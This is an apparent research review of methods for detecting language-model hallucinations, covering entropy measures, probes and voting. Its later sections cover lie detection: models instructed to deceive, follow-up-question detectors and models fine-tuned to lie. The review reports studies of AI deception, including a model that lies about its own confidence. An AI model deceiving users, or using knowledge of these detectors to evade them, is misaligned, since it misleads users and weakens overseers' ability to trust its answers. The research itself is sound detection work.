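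The Calibrated Entropy Score improves little on simpler measures. For the two models whose results the main text gives in full, its AUROC stayed within about 0.02 of plain perplexity's on every benchmark. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the score's AUROC was 0.66 for Llama 3 8B and 0.68 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for perplexity and 0.64 and 0.58 for semantic entropy. The researchers used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to measure performance. This probably matters little for a version without labels, but it means they did not test the score on new questions.

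Token entropies from a single pass differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 72 of the 80 combinations, though the typical difference in average entropy was only a fifth of a standard deviation. The score distinguishes right from wrong answers less well when they are shorter than ten tokens, and not at all if the model is equally certain of both. Villani and colleagues tested only short answers in which the model always chose the most probable token, and left longer texts for later work.

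### Comparisons on equal terms

Studies that introduce a detector usually use their own models, prompts and datasets, so their results are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to questions from 17 datasets. They sampled five more answers to each question, and every detector that compares samples used those five. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the researchers excluded the abstentions.

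The table gives the average AUROC on eight question-answering datasets for some of the detectors. Lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers share. The semantic entropy probe learns to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer. It requires repeated sampling only during training. The truth probe learns from answers labelled as right or wrong.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
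|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Reported belief | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Truth probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity for all four models, the opposite of what one would expect from the *Nature* study. Perplexity here was measured on the model's own answer to the question. Judging these answers is easier than judging headlines or superstitions, because the answers don't come from different authors with different styles.

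The reversal may be partly due to the number of samples, since five answers give a coarser estimate than ten. But lexical similarity used the same five answers and also beat semantic entropy every time, so grouping the answers by meaning discarded useful information. If entropy is calculated only from the number of answers in each group, five answers can produce just seven different values, whereas a similarity score can take many. Some of the datasets are also multiple-choice, so the answers hardly vary in wording and grouping them by meaning adds little. Another dataset, TruthfulQA, was built to elicit popular mistakes, which a model may repeat across samples.

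On mathematics problems, semantic entropy was barely better than chance for the two Llama models, scoring 0.51 and 0.52. A version of SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other samples support or contradict the answer, scored 0.81 and 0.77. The answers include several steps of reasoning, and two correct solutions that take different steps may not imply each other. Semantic entropy would then count them as a disagreement.

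The semantic entropy probe usually does better than semantic entropy itself, which it was trained to predict, by as much as 0.185 for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gain may come from averaging out sampling noise over many training questions. The hidden state also contains other information about whether an answer is right, and for Llama 3.1 8B the probe's score was almost the same as the truth probe's. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the semantic entropy probe had no advantage over semantic entropy.

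Both probes were trained on questions from the same dataset as the test questions. The trained classifier in the *Nature* study lost accuracy when its training questions came from different datasets, so the table probably overstates how well probes would work on unfamiliar questions. Probes also need access to the model's internals, while sampling does not. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated sampling consistently required the most computation. The extra computation often brought no gain on question answering, though it helped more on reasoning and code.

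None of the more than 500 scores in the benchmark's main table is below 0.5, although many are only slightly above it. A detector that performs at chance should score below 0.5 about half the time, so the direction of some scores may have been chosen after the labels were known. If so, some of the weakest detectors actually rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, reports this kind of reversal. In a small test with 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three of the six detectors, including semantic entropy, gave higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. The best detector, reported belief, had an AUROC of 0.688. These models are much weaker than those people normally use, so the result is mainly a warning to check on labelled examples that a detector scores hallucinations higher before relying on it.

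Since the ranking of detectors changes with the model and the task, combining several may be safer than choosing one. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) converts each detector's score into a share: approximately how many of the questions the model is known to answer well score at least as high. A share of 2% means the score would be unusual for such a question. The method flags a hallucination if one share is very small or several are fairly small, with thresholds that limit the rate of false alarms. On four models and two datasets, the combination was consistently good, while single scores, including semantic entropy, varied widely in quality.

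However, their labels favour methods that look for disagreement. A question counts as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resemble the reference answer. A model that answers correctly 15 times out of 20 therefore counts as hallucinating, even though its most common answer is right.

### Declining to answer when two samples disagree

In the most recent test on leading models, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, asking each one twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers. The drop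 in wrong answers shows that disagreement still helps identify errors in models far more capable than those in the *Nature* study.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.6 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.1. Two independent samples agree on the right answer with probability 0.36 and on a wrong one with probability 0.04. Answering only when the two samples agree therefore cuts errors from 40% to 4%, but it also cuts correct answers from 60% to 36%. The system then scores much lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. But if a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and an unanswered question scores zero, the average score rises from −0.60 to 0.24.

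Kalai and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The system with two samples then outscored the model alone for all four models at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had never answered. They still guessed too often, even though the questions stated the penalty. The check removes many of those guesses, but it lets through any wrong answer that the model gives twice.

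## Why are some false answers given with low entropy?

Semantic entropy cannot flag a false answer that a model repeats in every sample. Some of these answers are errors learned from the training text, but a model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly, or give a false answer because of a mistake it has just made. The cause matters because changing the prompt or using a second model can expose some of these errors but not others.

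### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors that ignorance can't explain. An error counts if it passes three checks:

1. After three solved examples, the model answers the question correctly in all six attempts, one with the most probable tokens and five with some randomness.
2. After a harmless change to the prompt, its most probable answer is wrong.
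3. Its certainty about the wrong answer is above a threshold.

In one of the changed prompts, the user sounds like a child who wants help with a school project. Another contains typing errors and presents the answers as coming from a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. They set each threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

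They tested versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters on trivia questions and real Google searches. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions were above the certainty threshold. The largest model's errors were at least as certain as those of a smaller model from the same family.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more ordinary prompts. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Such changes produced errors on 4% to 14% of the questions the model knew, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Under the ordinary prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors were made with high certainty. For Mistral on the Google searches, about 9% of known answers became errors and a fifth of these had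 low semantic entropy, or roughly one confident error for every 50 known questions.

Six correct answers under one prompt don't prove that the model knows something. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass that check 53% of the time. The researchers therefore tried to recover the right answers by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. The list was the difference between the average activations for right answers and for wrong ones. On the trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Some of the knowledge behind the known questions was therefore still available when the model got them wrong.

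The confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on the Google searches, errors with low semantic entropy under both of two prompts made up 18% of those with low semantic entropy under either, compared with 6% for random selections of its errors. Most of these errors still disappeared or became less certain when the prompt changed, so varying the prompt as well as the random seed should reveal many of them through disagreement between answers.

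Systems that decline to answer when the model is uncertain missed many of these confident errors, partly by definition. The comparison in *HACK* is more informative because it includes methods that don't measure certainty. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the fewest confident errors, certainty-based methods caught more, and probes on the hidden state caught the most. Training the probe on extra examples of confident errors improved on existing methods by another one to five percentage points.

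### After the first mistake

In a long answer, the model predicts each claim from the text before it, including its own earlier claims. Suppose a model invents the detail that a chemist studied in Leeds. A later sentence about her student years in Leeds is then easy to predict, and repeated samples that continue from the same text will tend to agree on it.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, followed this process token by token. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers on 401 topics. Claude then split the answers into claims and searched the web for support. At each token, Chakrabarti also compared the model's probabilities with those of a larger model, which the paper calls the oracle. For a possible next token x, the disagreement is

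δ(x) = ln P_model(x) − ln P_oracle(x).

If x is drawn from the smaller model's probabilities, the average squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second risk. The average disagreement E[δ] is the number of extra nats needed to encode the smaller model's output with the oracle's probabilities. Risk measures how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens.

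Suppose the smaller model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 and "Hull" 0.1, while the oracle gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The two models nearly agree about Leeds, but the smaller one is a hundred times as likely to say Hull. The average disagreement is 0.37 nats, so the squared bias is 0.13, while the risk is 2.0. The smaller model's entropy is 0.33 nats. If the oracle also gave the cities 0.9 and 0.1, bias and risk would both be zero, but the smaller model's entropy would still be 0.33. The smaller model's probabilities alone therefore don't determine the risk, although its entropy may still be correlated with the risk.

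Entropy and risk did rise together at the first unsupported claim. For the model with 8 billion parameters, entropy jumped from 0.57 to 1.39 nats, and the square root of the risk from 0.75 to 1.51. The excess entropy then halved in about 0.2 tokens, whereas the excess in the square root of the risk took 4.4 tokens to halve. In all four models, entropy lost half its excess in less than one token, while risk took three to five.

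These periods are still short. After 15 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, only about a tenth of the excess risk remains. In the fitted curves, entropy settles 10–45% above its earlier level, and the square root of the risk settles no more than 9% above its own. Lingering risk could therefore help explain an error in the next sentence, but is unlikely to explain one several paragraphs later.

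Chakrabarti then computed semantic entropy for the first unsupported claim in a run and for the unsupported claims directly after it:

| Qwen3 model | Semantic entropy, first claim | Semantic entropy, following claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
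| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the claims that followed, and there were almost four times as many of them overall. That ratio depends heavily on the smallest model, and falls from 6.0 to 2.2 as the models get larger. The comparison also leaves out supported claims. If their semantic entropy also falls later in an answer, the measure might still separate true from false claims about as well as before.

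Unsupported claims were also more likely after other unsupported claims. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. Limiting the comparison to these mixed answers removes only some of the effect of difficult topics, because a biography may be reliable about a person's career and then wrong throughout a paragraph about their childhood.

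Chakrabarti tested for a causal effect by changing the model's probabilities at points of strong disagreement so that the risk fell while the average disagreement stayed the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. But the change makes the model avoid tokens on which the oracle disagrees unusually strongly, so the improvement may come from the oracle's better knowledge. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve, since a practical system would have to work without the oracle.

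The paper's title overstates the effect of size. On these topics, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and about 72% at the end. For a version with 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 11% to about 28%. The larger model's error rate rose much more in relative terms, but it was still far more accurate at the end of an answer than the smaller one was at the start.

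All the measurements of bias and risk use the oracle as a substitute for the truth. Disagreement between the smaller model and the oracle is therefore small when both have learned the same popular mistake, and large when the smaller model is right and the oracle is wrong. Differences in style also increase it. A classifier based on the disagreement distinguished supported from unsupported tokens with an AUROC of only 0.68–0.71.

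A larger Qwen3 model used as the oracle is especially likely to share the smaller model's mistakes, so Chakrabarti repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer. Entropy again fell fastest, but the excess in the square root of the risk now halved in about 1.5 tokens. Some of the difference may come from translating between the two models' vocabularies. Using another developer's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

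### Errors that models share

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes answers more accurate. They asked five open-weight models from three families yes-or-no questions, sampling each model 25 times per question. The questions included 100 about facts and 35 expert-level ones from Humanity's Last Exam. The table compares the average accuracy of single answers with that of a majority vote.

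| Model | Facts, single answer | Facts, majority | Expert questions, single answer | Expert questions, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Voting made little difference in most cases. The samples are too small to rule out gains of a few percentage points, but a vote over 25 answers would help far more than that if each answer independently had a 70% chance of being right. Instead, the model tends to be right nearly every time on some questions and wrong nearly every time on others. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

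Pooling the five models into 125 votes did not reliably help either. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, no voting method beat chance, but this is a weak test because voting cannot recover an answer that no model has. The very low scores on the expert questions also need careful interpretation, because Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions selected after leading models had failed them.

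Yes-or-no questions exaggerate agreement on errors because they have only one wrong answer, so mathematics problems are more informative. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. When a model's most common answer was wrong, 65–87% of its wrong answers were the same. When several models got a problem wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 53% of the time. On harder competition problems, wrong answers varied more, and the most common one made up 20–63% of them.

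The researchers also showed the models 10,000 strings of random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that models share tendencies that do not come from shared knowledge. The models may, for example, tend to pick a letter that appears in the string. That tendency would explain little about why they agree on a false fact.

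A more refined vote is designed to find the true answer even when only a minority gives it. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but it gets only 80% of the votes, so Harrisburg wins.

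The method requires a minority that knows both the truth and the popular mistake. On the expert questions, the opposite of the method's recommendation was right 80% of the time, while on the other questions it did no better than chance. The models predicted each other's answers better than they predicted the truth. The conference version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, concludes that agreement among AI systems does not prove that an answer is correct.

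Other results give more support to comparing models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can select correct answers to reasoning problems better than models trained to grade each step, which it attributes to the weak correlation between the models' errors. In *HACK*, when a change of prompt caused errors on known questions, the overlap between two models' errors was only 9–16%, so a second model would expose most errors of this kind. A second model would be much less useful against a misconception that both models learned from the same websites.

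Letting the models talk to each other first removes some of this benefit, because one may adopt another's answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that some groups confidently agreed on false claims.

### What later training does to confidence

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model further on examples of good replies and on scores from people or automatic graders. A common objective rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. In the ideal solution,

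new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, which is an entropy of 0.67 nats. If the grader scores the first answer 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. Its probability rises to 0.97 and the entropy falls to 0.14 nats. The effect is the same whether the grader prefers the answer because it is true or because it sounds convincing. Low entropy after such training can therefore reflect the grader's preferences as much as the model's knowledge.

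Measurements on released models fit this account only loosely. Simhi and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. About 20% of the original Mistral's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The Llama and Gemma models changed similarly.

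The effect of tuning on detection depends on the measure. In *HACK*, the share of Mistral's errors that semantic entropy classed as certain rose from 11% to 23% on trivia and from 20% to 31% on Google searches. But with first-token probability, the share on Google searches fell from 40% to 29%. The researchers set the threshold separately for each model, so it may be higher for a tuned model that is more certain of its right answers too. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training on scores from that of training on example replies, because a released model may have had both.

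### Raw scores and probes

When all samples agree, a detector needs other information to distinguish true answers from false ones. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token before turning them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 7 for two possible tokens give the same probabilities, 0.993 and 0.007, as logits of 5 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is also informative, since earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble the training data.

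The method groups sampled answers by meaning, averages the negative logits of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within each group, and divides by the total number of samples. A lower result means less uncertainty. If all the answers share one meaning, the result is the average over all of them, and it can differ between two questions that both have a semantic entropy of zero.

Ma and colleagues tested two models on English trivia and on Chinese factual questions. In some cases, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy necessarily has an AUROC of 0.5 on unanimous answers. The new score reached 0.59 to 0.67 on them. Over all questions, the new score raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06.

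The gain is modest and has weak theoretical support. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, unchanged. So ordinary training does not require the overall logit level to be informative, and whether it is may vary from model to model.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, train a probe on questions with known answers to predict whether a model's answer will be right. The probe uses the model's hidden state before it starts writing. A second small classifier combines the probe's score with semantic entropy. The table shows the AUROC on trivia questions.

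| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Combining the probe with semantic entropy helped most with Qwen, many of whose answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe's scores for these answers varied, and the wrong ones often got higher risk scores. But across all four models and three question sets, the combination raised the AUROC over semantic entropy alone in five cases and lowered it in seven. Each test had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

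AUROC also doesn't show a problem for systems that must keep their error rate below a fixed limit. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions get unanimous answers, and 60 of those answers are wrong. Semantic entropy gives all 400 the same score, so even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, with an error rate of 15%. A probe can rank the 400 answers so that the system can decline the riskiest ones.

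Phillips and colleagues measured the gap between the actual error rate and the chosen limit, for limits between 5% and 30%. For Gemma on trivia, adding the probe reduced the average gap from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points. For Qwen on biomedical questions, the gap grew from 19.7 to 38.9 points. The probe can therefore remove the floor that unanimous errors create, but users need labelled answers to check that it does so for their model and questions.

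## Do lies show up in a model's token probabilities?

When a model tells the same lie every time, its answers have zero semantic entropy, just as they would if it repeated a true answer or an honest mistake. This would happen, for example, if a model playing a sales agent always told patients that sotorasib targets G12D.

If a model is told to lie about the capital of France and picks evenly among Berlin, Madrid, Rome and London, its semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, while an honest model that always says "Paris" has an entropy of zero. But if the question is whether Paris is the capital, the only possible lie is "no", so the lying model's entropy is also zero. The spread of a lying model's answers depends on how many false answers the question allows and whether the prompt settles which one to give, so there is no reason to expect lying itself to raise or lower entropy. A better test is to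 ask again without the pressure to lie, as the MASK benchmark does, but this requires knowing which part of the prompt caused the lie.

A lie might still show up in the probabilities of individual tokens. A model that represents G12C as the right answer could leave some probability on it while writing "G12D", which would raise the entropy at that token. However, many current models reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning contains a decision to say "G12D", that answer is easy to predict, and any uncertainty would appear earlier in the text.

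### Entropy moves in both directions

*Confidently Deceptive* tested this with three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) on questions from three collections. ThoughtCrime has 100 dilemmas, each with an ethical and an unethical option. DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios with a motive to mislead, such as advertising a counterfeit luxury product. The 334 items from MASK concern known facts and disinformation.

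Each model answered under five instructions. The neutral instruction was to reason its way to an answer, and the persuasive one was to give the correct answer in a convincing style. The other three were to state an incorrect answer plainly, to make an incorrect answer look honest, and to make an incorrect answer look honest while delivering it with maximum certainty.

GPT-5 Nano then read the question, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled a response deceptive only if it found evidence of an attempt to mislead. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its "deceptive" labels, but Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-5 Nano's label on only 69.5% of 600 sampled responses.

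To measure entropy, the researchers took the 50 most probable tokens at each position, computed the entropy of their probabilities, and averaged it over the response. The table shows the change in this average, in nats, from the neutral response to the same item.

| Instruction | Collection | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | ThoughtCrime | −0.135 | +0.155 | +0.042 |
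| Plain falsehood | DeceptionBench | −0.452 | +0.146 | −0.008 |
| Plain falsehood | MASK | +0.125 | +0.098 | +0.004 |
| Honest-looking falsehood | ThoughtCrime | −0.055 | +0.226 | +0.073 |
| Honest-looking falsehood | DeceptionBench | −0.003 | +0.140 | +0.006 |
| Honest-looking falsehood | MASK | +0.037 | +0.094 | +0.024 |

On ThoughtCrime, plain falsehoods lowered Qwen's entropy by about an eighth and raised GPT-OSS's by about a fifth. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of lying would therefore work for GPT-OSS but tend to rate Qwen's lies as more truthful than its honest answers. Qwen's entropy also falls on some collections and rises on others, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its plain-falsehood run on MASK covers only 99 of the 334 items. The paper's summary also describes Qwen's changes on DeceptionBench and MASK as small, which does not fit a change of −0.452. These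 two runs may therefore not be comparable with the others. With the honest-looking instruction, none of Qwen's three changes is clearly different from zero.

The averages include the reasoning, a defence of the answer and some self-assessments, so they may partly reflect a change in what the model was writing about. On ThoughtCrime, for example, GPT-OSS wrote an average of 665 tokens for a plain falsehood and 485 for a neutral answer. The researchers also measured the final answer alone, where they could locate it. On ThoughtCrime, the average probability of its tokens fell from 0.973 for true answers to 0.853 for false ones with Qwen, but barely changed with GPT-OSS (0.975 to 0.967) or GLM (0.942 to 0.946). The small changes in these two models are what one would expect if the reasoning had already settled the choice between two options.

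### Asking about the answer

The models also assessed their own answers. For reported belief, each model chose one of ten categories, from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". A separate question measured commitment, meaning how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged.

A third measure, P(True), uses the probability of a different token. The researchers showed the model the question and its earlier answer in a new conversation, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, without having the model generate a reply. P(True) is the probability of "True" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If "True" has a probability of 0.06 and "False" 0.54, P(True) is 0.1.

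The next table gives the AUROC for separating deceptive responses from the rest when nothing in the instruction asked for a falsehood.

| Sign of deception | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reported belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
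| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Reported belief did best in every column, and anyone who can query the model can use it. For GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, however, token probability did better, scoring 0.754 against 0.600 for reported belief. These figures are based on only 33 and 27 deceptive responses, respectively, because GPT-OSS rarely deceived without being instructed to. Under the neutral instruction, its average reported belief was 0.78 for deceptive responses and 0.76 for the others. If this pattern held in a larger sample, reported belief would be useless for detecting deception in this model.

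With all five instructions pooled, reported belief reached an AUROC of up to 0.99, but part of that score comes from recognizing which responses had an instruction to be wrong. Token probability was still inconsistent across models. On DeceptionBench it scored 0.86 for GPT-OSS, 0.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for GLM, so GLM's deceptive responses tended to have higher token probabilities than its honest ones.

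Low reported belief could be an echo of the instruction or the role. To check this, the researchers also asked for reported belief in a new conversation that contained only the question and the answer. These are the averages for responses to the neutral instruction:

| Model and collection | Belief, deceptive | Belief, other | P(True), deceptive | P(True), other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
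| Qwen, MASK | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The difference in belief persists in a new conversation. P(True) shows a similar difference for Qwen but not for GLM. When GLM had answered a ThoughtCrime dilemma incorrectly as instructed, its P(True) for the answer was still 0.57 to 0.61, while its reported belief in the new conversation was 0.17 to 0.25. Both measures rely on nearly the same question, so at least one is a poor guide to what GLM represents as true. The researchers could not compute P(True) for GPT-OSS because the model put almost no probability on either word at that position.

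Asking for a more confident tone also did little to change reported belief. When the instruction to look honest also called for maximum certainty, the average commitment of Qwen's deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime rose from 0.44 to 0.85, but reported belief stayed near zero (0.07 and 0.05). In 37 of 47 comparisons between two deceptive responses to the same prompt, annotators judged the one with higher commitment more likely to influence them.

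A low belief is harder to interpret when the answer is not a factual claim. In the counterfeit example, Qwen recommended describing the product's luxurious look without naming a brand, and rated this answer "almost certainly incorrect". A sales strategy can be dishonest but not false in the way that "G12D" is, so the rating may mean that the answer was wrong to give. The MASK results are easier to interpret because many MASK items concern plain facts. None of these tests instructed the model to hide its belief, but a model that is lying to a user could also lie when that user asks how likely the answer is to be true.

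### Follow-up questions that seem to have nothing to do with the lie

An earlier method does not rely on the model to admit that it lied. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", so they wrote 48 other yes-or-no questions. Half had some connection with lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), ten were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and 14 were ambiguous or nonsensical, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.

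The detector works in three steps:

1. After the suspected lie, ask one of the questions and record whether "yes" or "no" is the model's most likely answer.
2. Reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, until all 48 have an answer.
3. Multiply each answer by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability that the model lied.

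The weights come from logistic regression on 1,792 true and false answers by GPT-3.5, which had instructions either to be honest or to lie.

Many questions can add up to a good lie detector even if each gives only weak evidence. In a forum comment, *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, one of the paper's authors reports asking models whether their previous statement was accurate. The honest model answered "yes" 95% of the time and the lying one 73%. A "no" is therefore 5.4 times as likely from the liar and gives 2.4 bits of evidence of lying, while a "yes" gives only 0.4 bits of evidence of honesty. On average, a liar's answer gives 0.38 bits of evidence that it is lying. Twenty independent questions of the same quality would give 7.6 bits, or odds of nearly 200 to 1. Real answers are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

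The detector was almost perfect on new questions to GPT-3.5, but less accurate for lies that served a goal. In 52 role-played scenarios, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, its AUROC was 0.76. When the model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by a user, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance.

The probabilities of "yes" and "no" can contain evidence of lying that the answer alone doesn't show. Suppose an honest model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, a lying model gives it 0.6, and both give the rest to "no". Both answer "yes", but the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by 2.2 nats for the honest model and 0.4 for the lying one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the detector on these differences. The table shows the AUROC of both versions for each group of questions.

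| Follow-up questions | One-topic lies, words | One-topic lies, probabilities | Goal-directed lies, words | Goal-directed lies, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About lying | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Factual | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

These lies showed up in the token probabilities of later answers, not in those of the lie itself. The ambiguous questions are the most surprising case because they have no true answer to lie about. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that they don't understand why such questions work across different models.

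The detector apparently responds more to the model's disposition to lie than to the lie itself. Its score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when the researchers had prompted the model to lie but it had not yet done so, and it could miss a lie if they then instructed the model to be truthful. When they replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It could therefore separate lies from errors, which the entropy of repeated answers can't do.

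That experiment is especially useful because the first version of the paper defined a lie broadly, as any wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition would include the confident mistakes that harmless changes of wording can cause. The conference version, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2024), also requires the model to have an incentive to state the falsehood.

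### Lies that come from training

Most of these lies are prompted lying, in which an instruction or situation in the prompt induces the lie. A developer would be more worried about trained lying, which fine-tuning has built into the model, because the prompt gives no hint of it. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned to lie, although it scored 0.46 on one of their nine Llama versions. But they had trained these models to lie in answer to every question, which makes the lying unusually conspicuous.

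Cooney and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026. They first measured prompted lying in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. They wrote 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying for various reasons, and half of the latter also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They compared four detectors:

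- An updated follow-up classifier, which uses the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions.
- The Apollo probe, an existing method that reads the activations at the tokens of the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, their own method, which asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its one-word answer.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply.

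All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between their accuracy and an index of the models' general ability. This weakens the worry that lies necessarily become harder to detect as models become more capable, at least for prompted lies.

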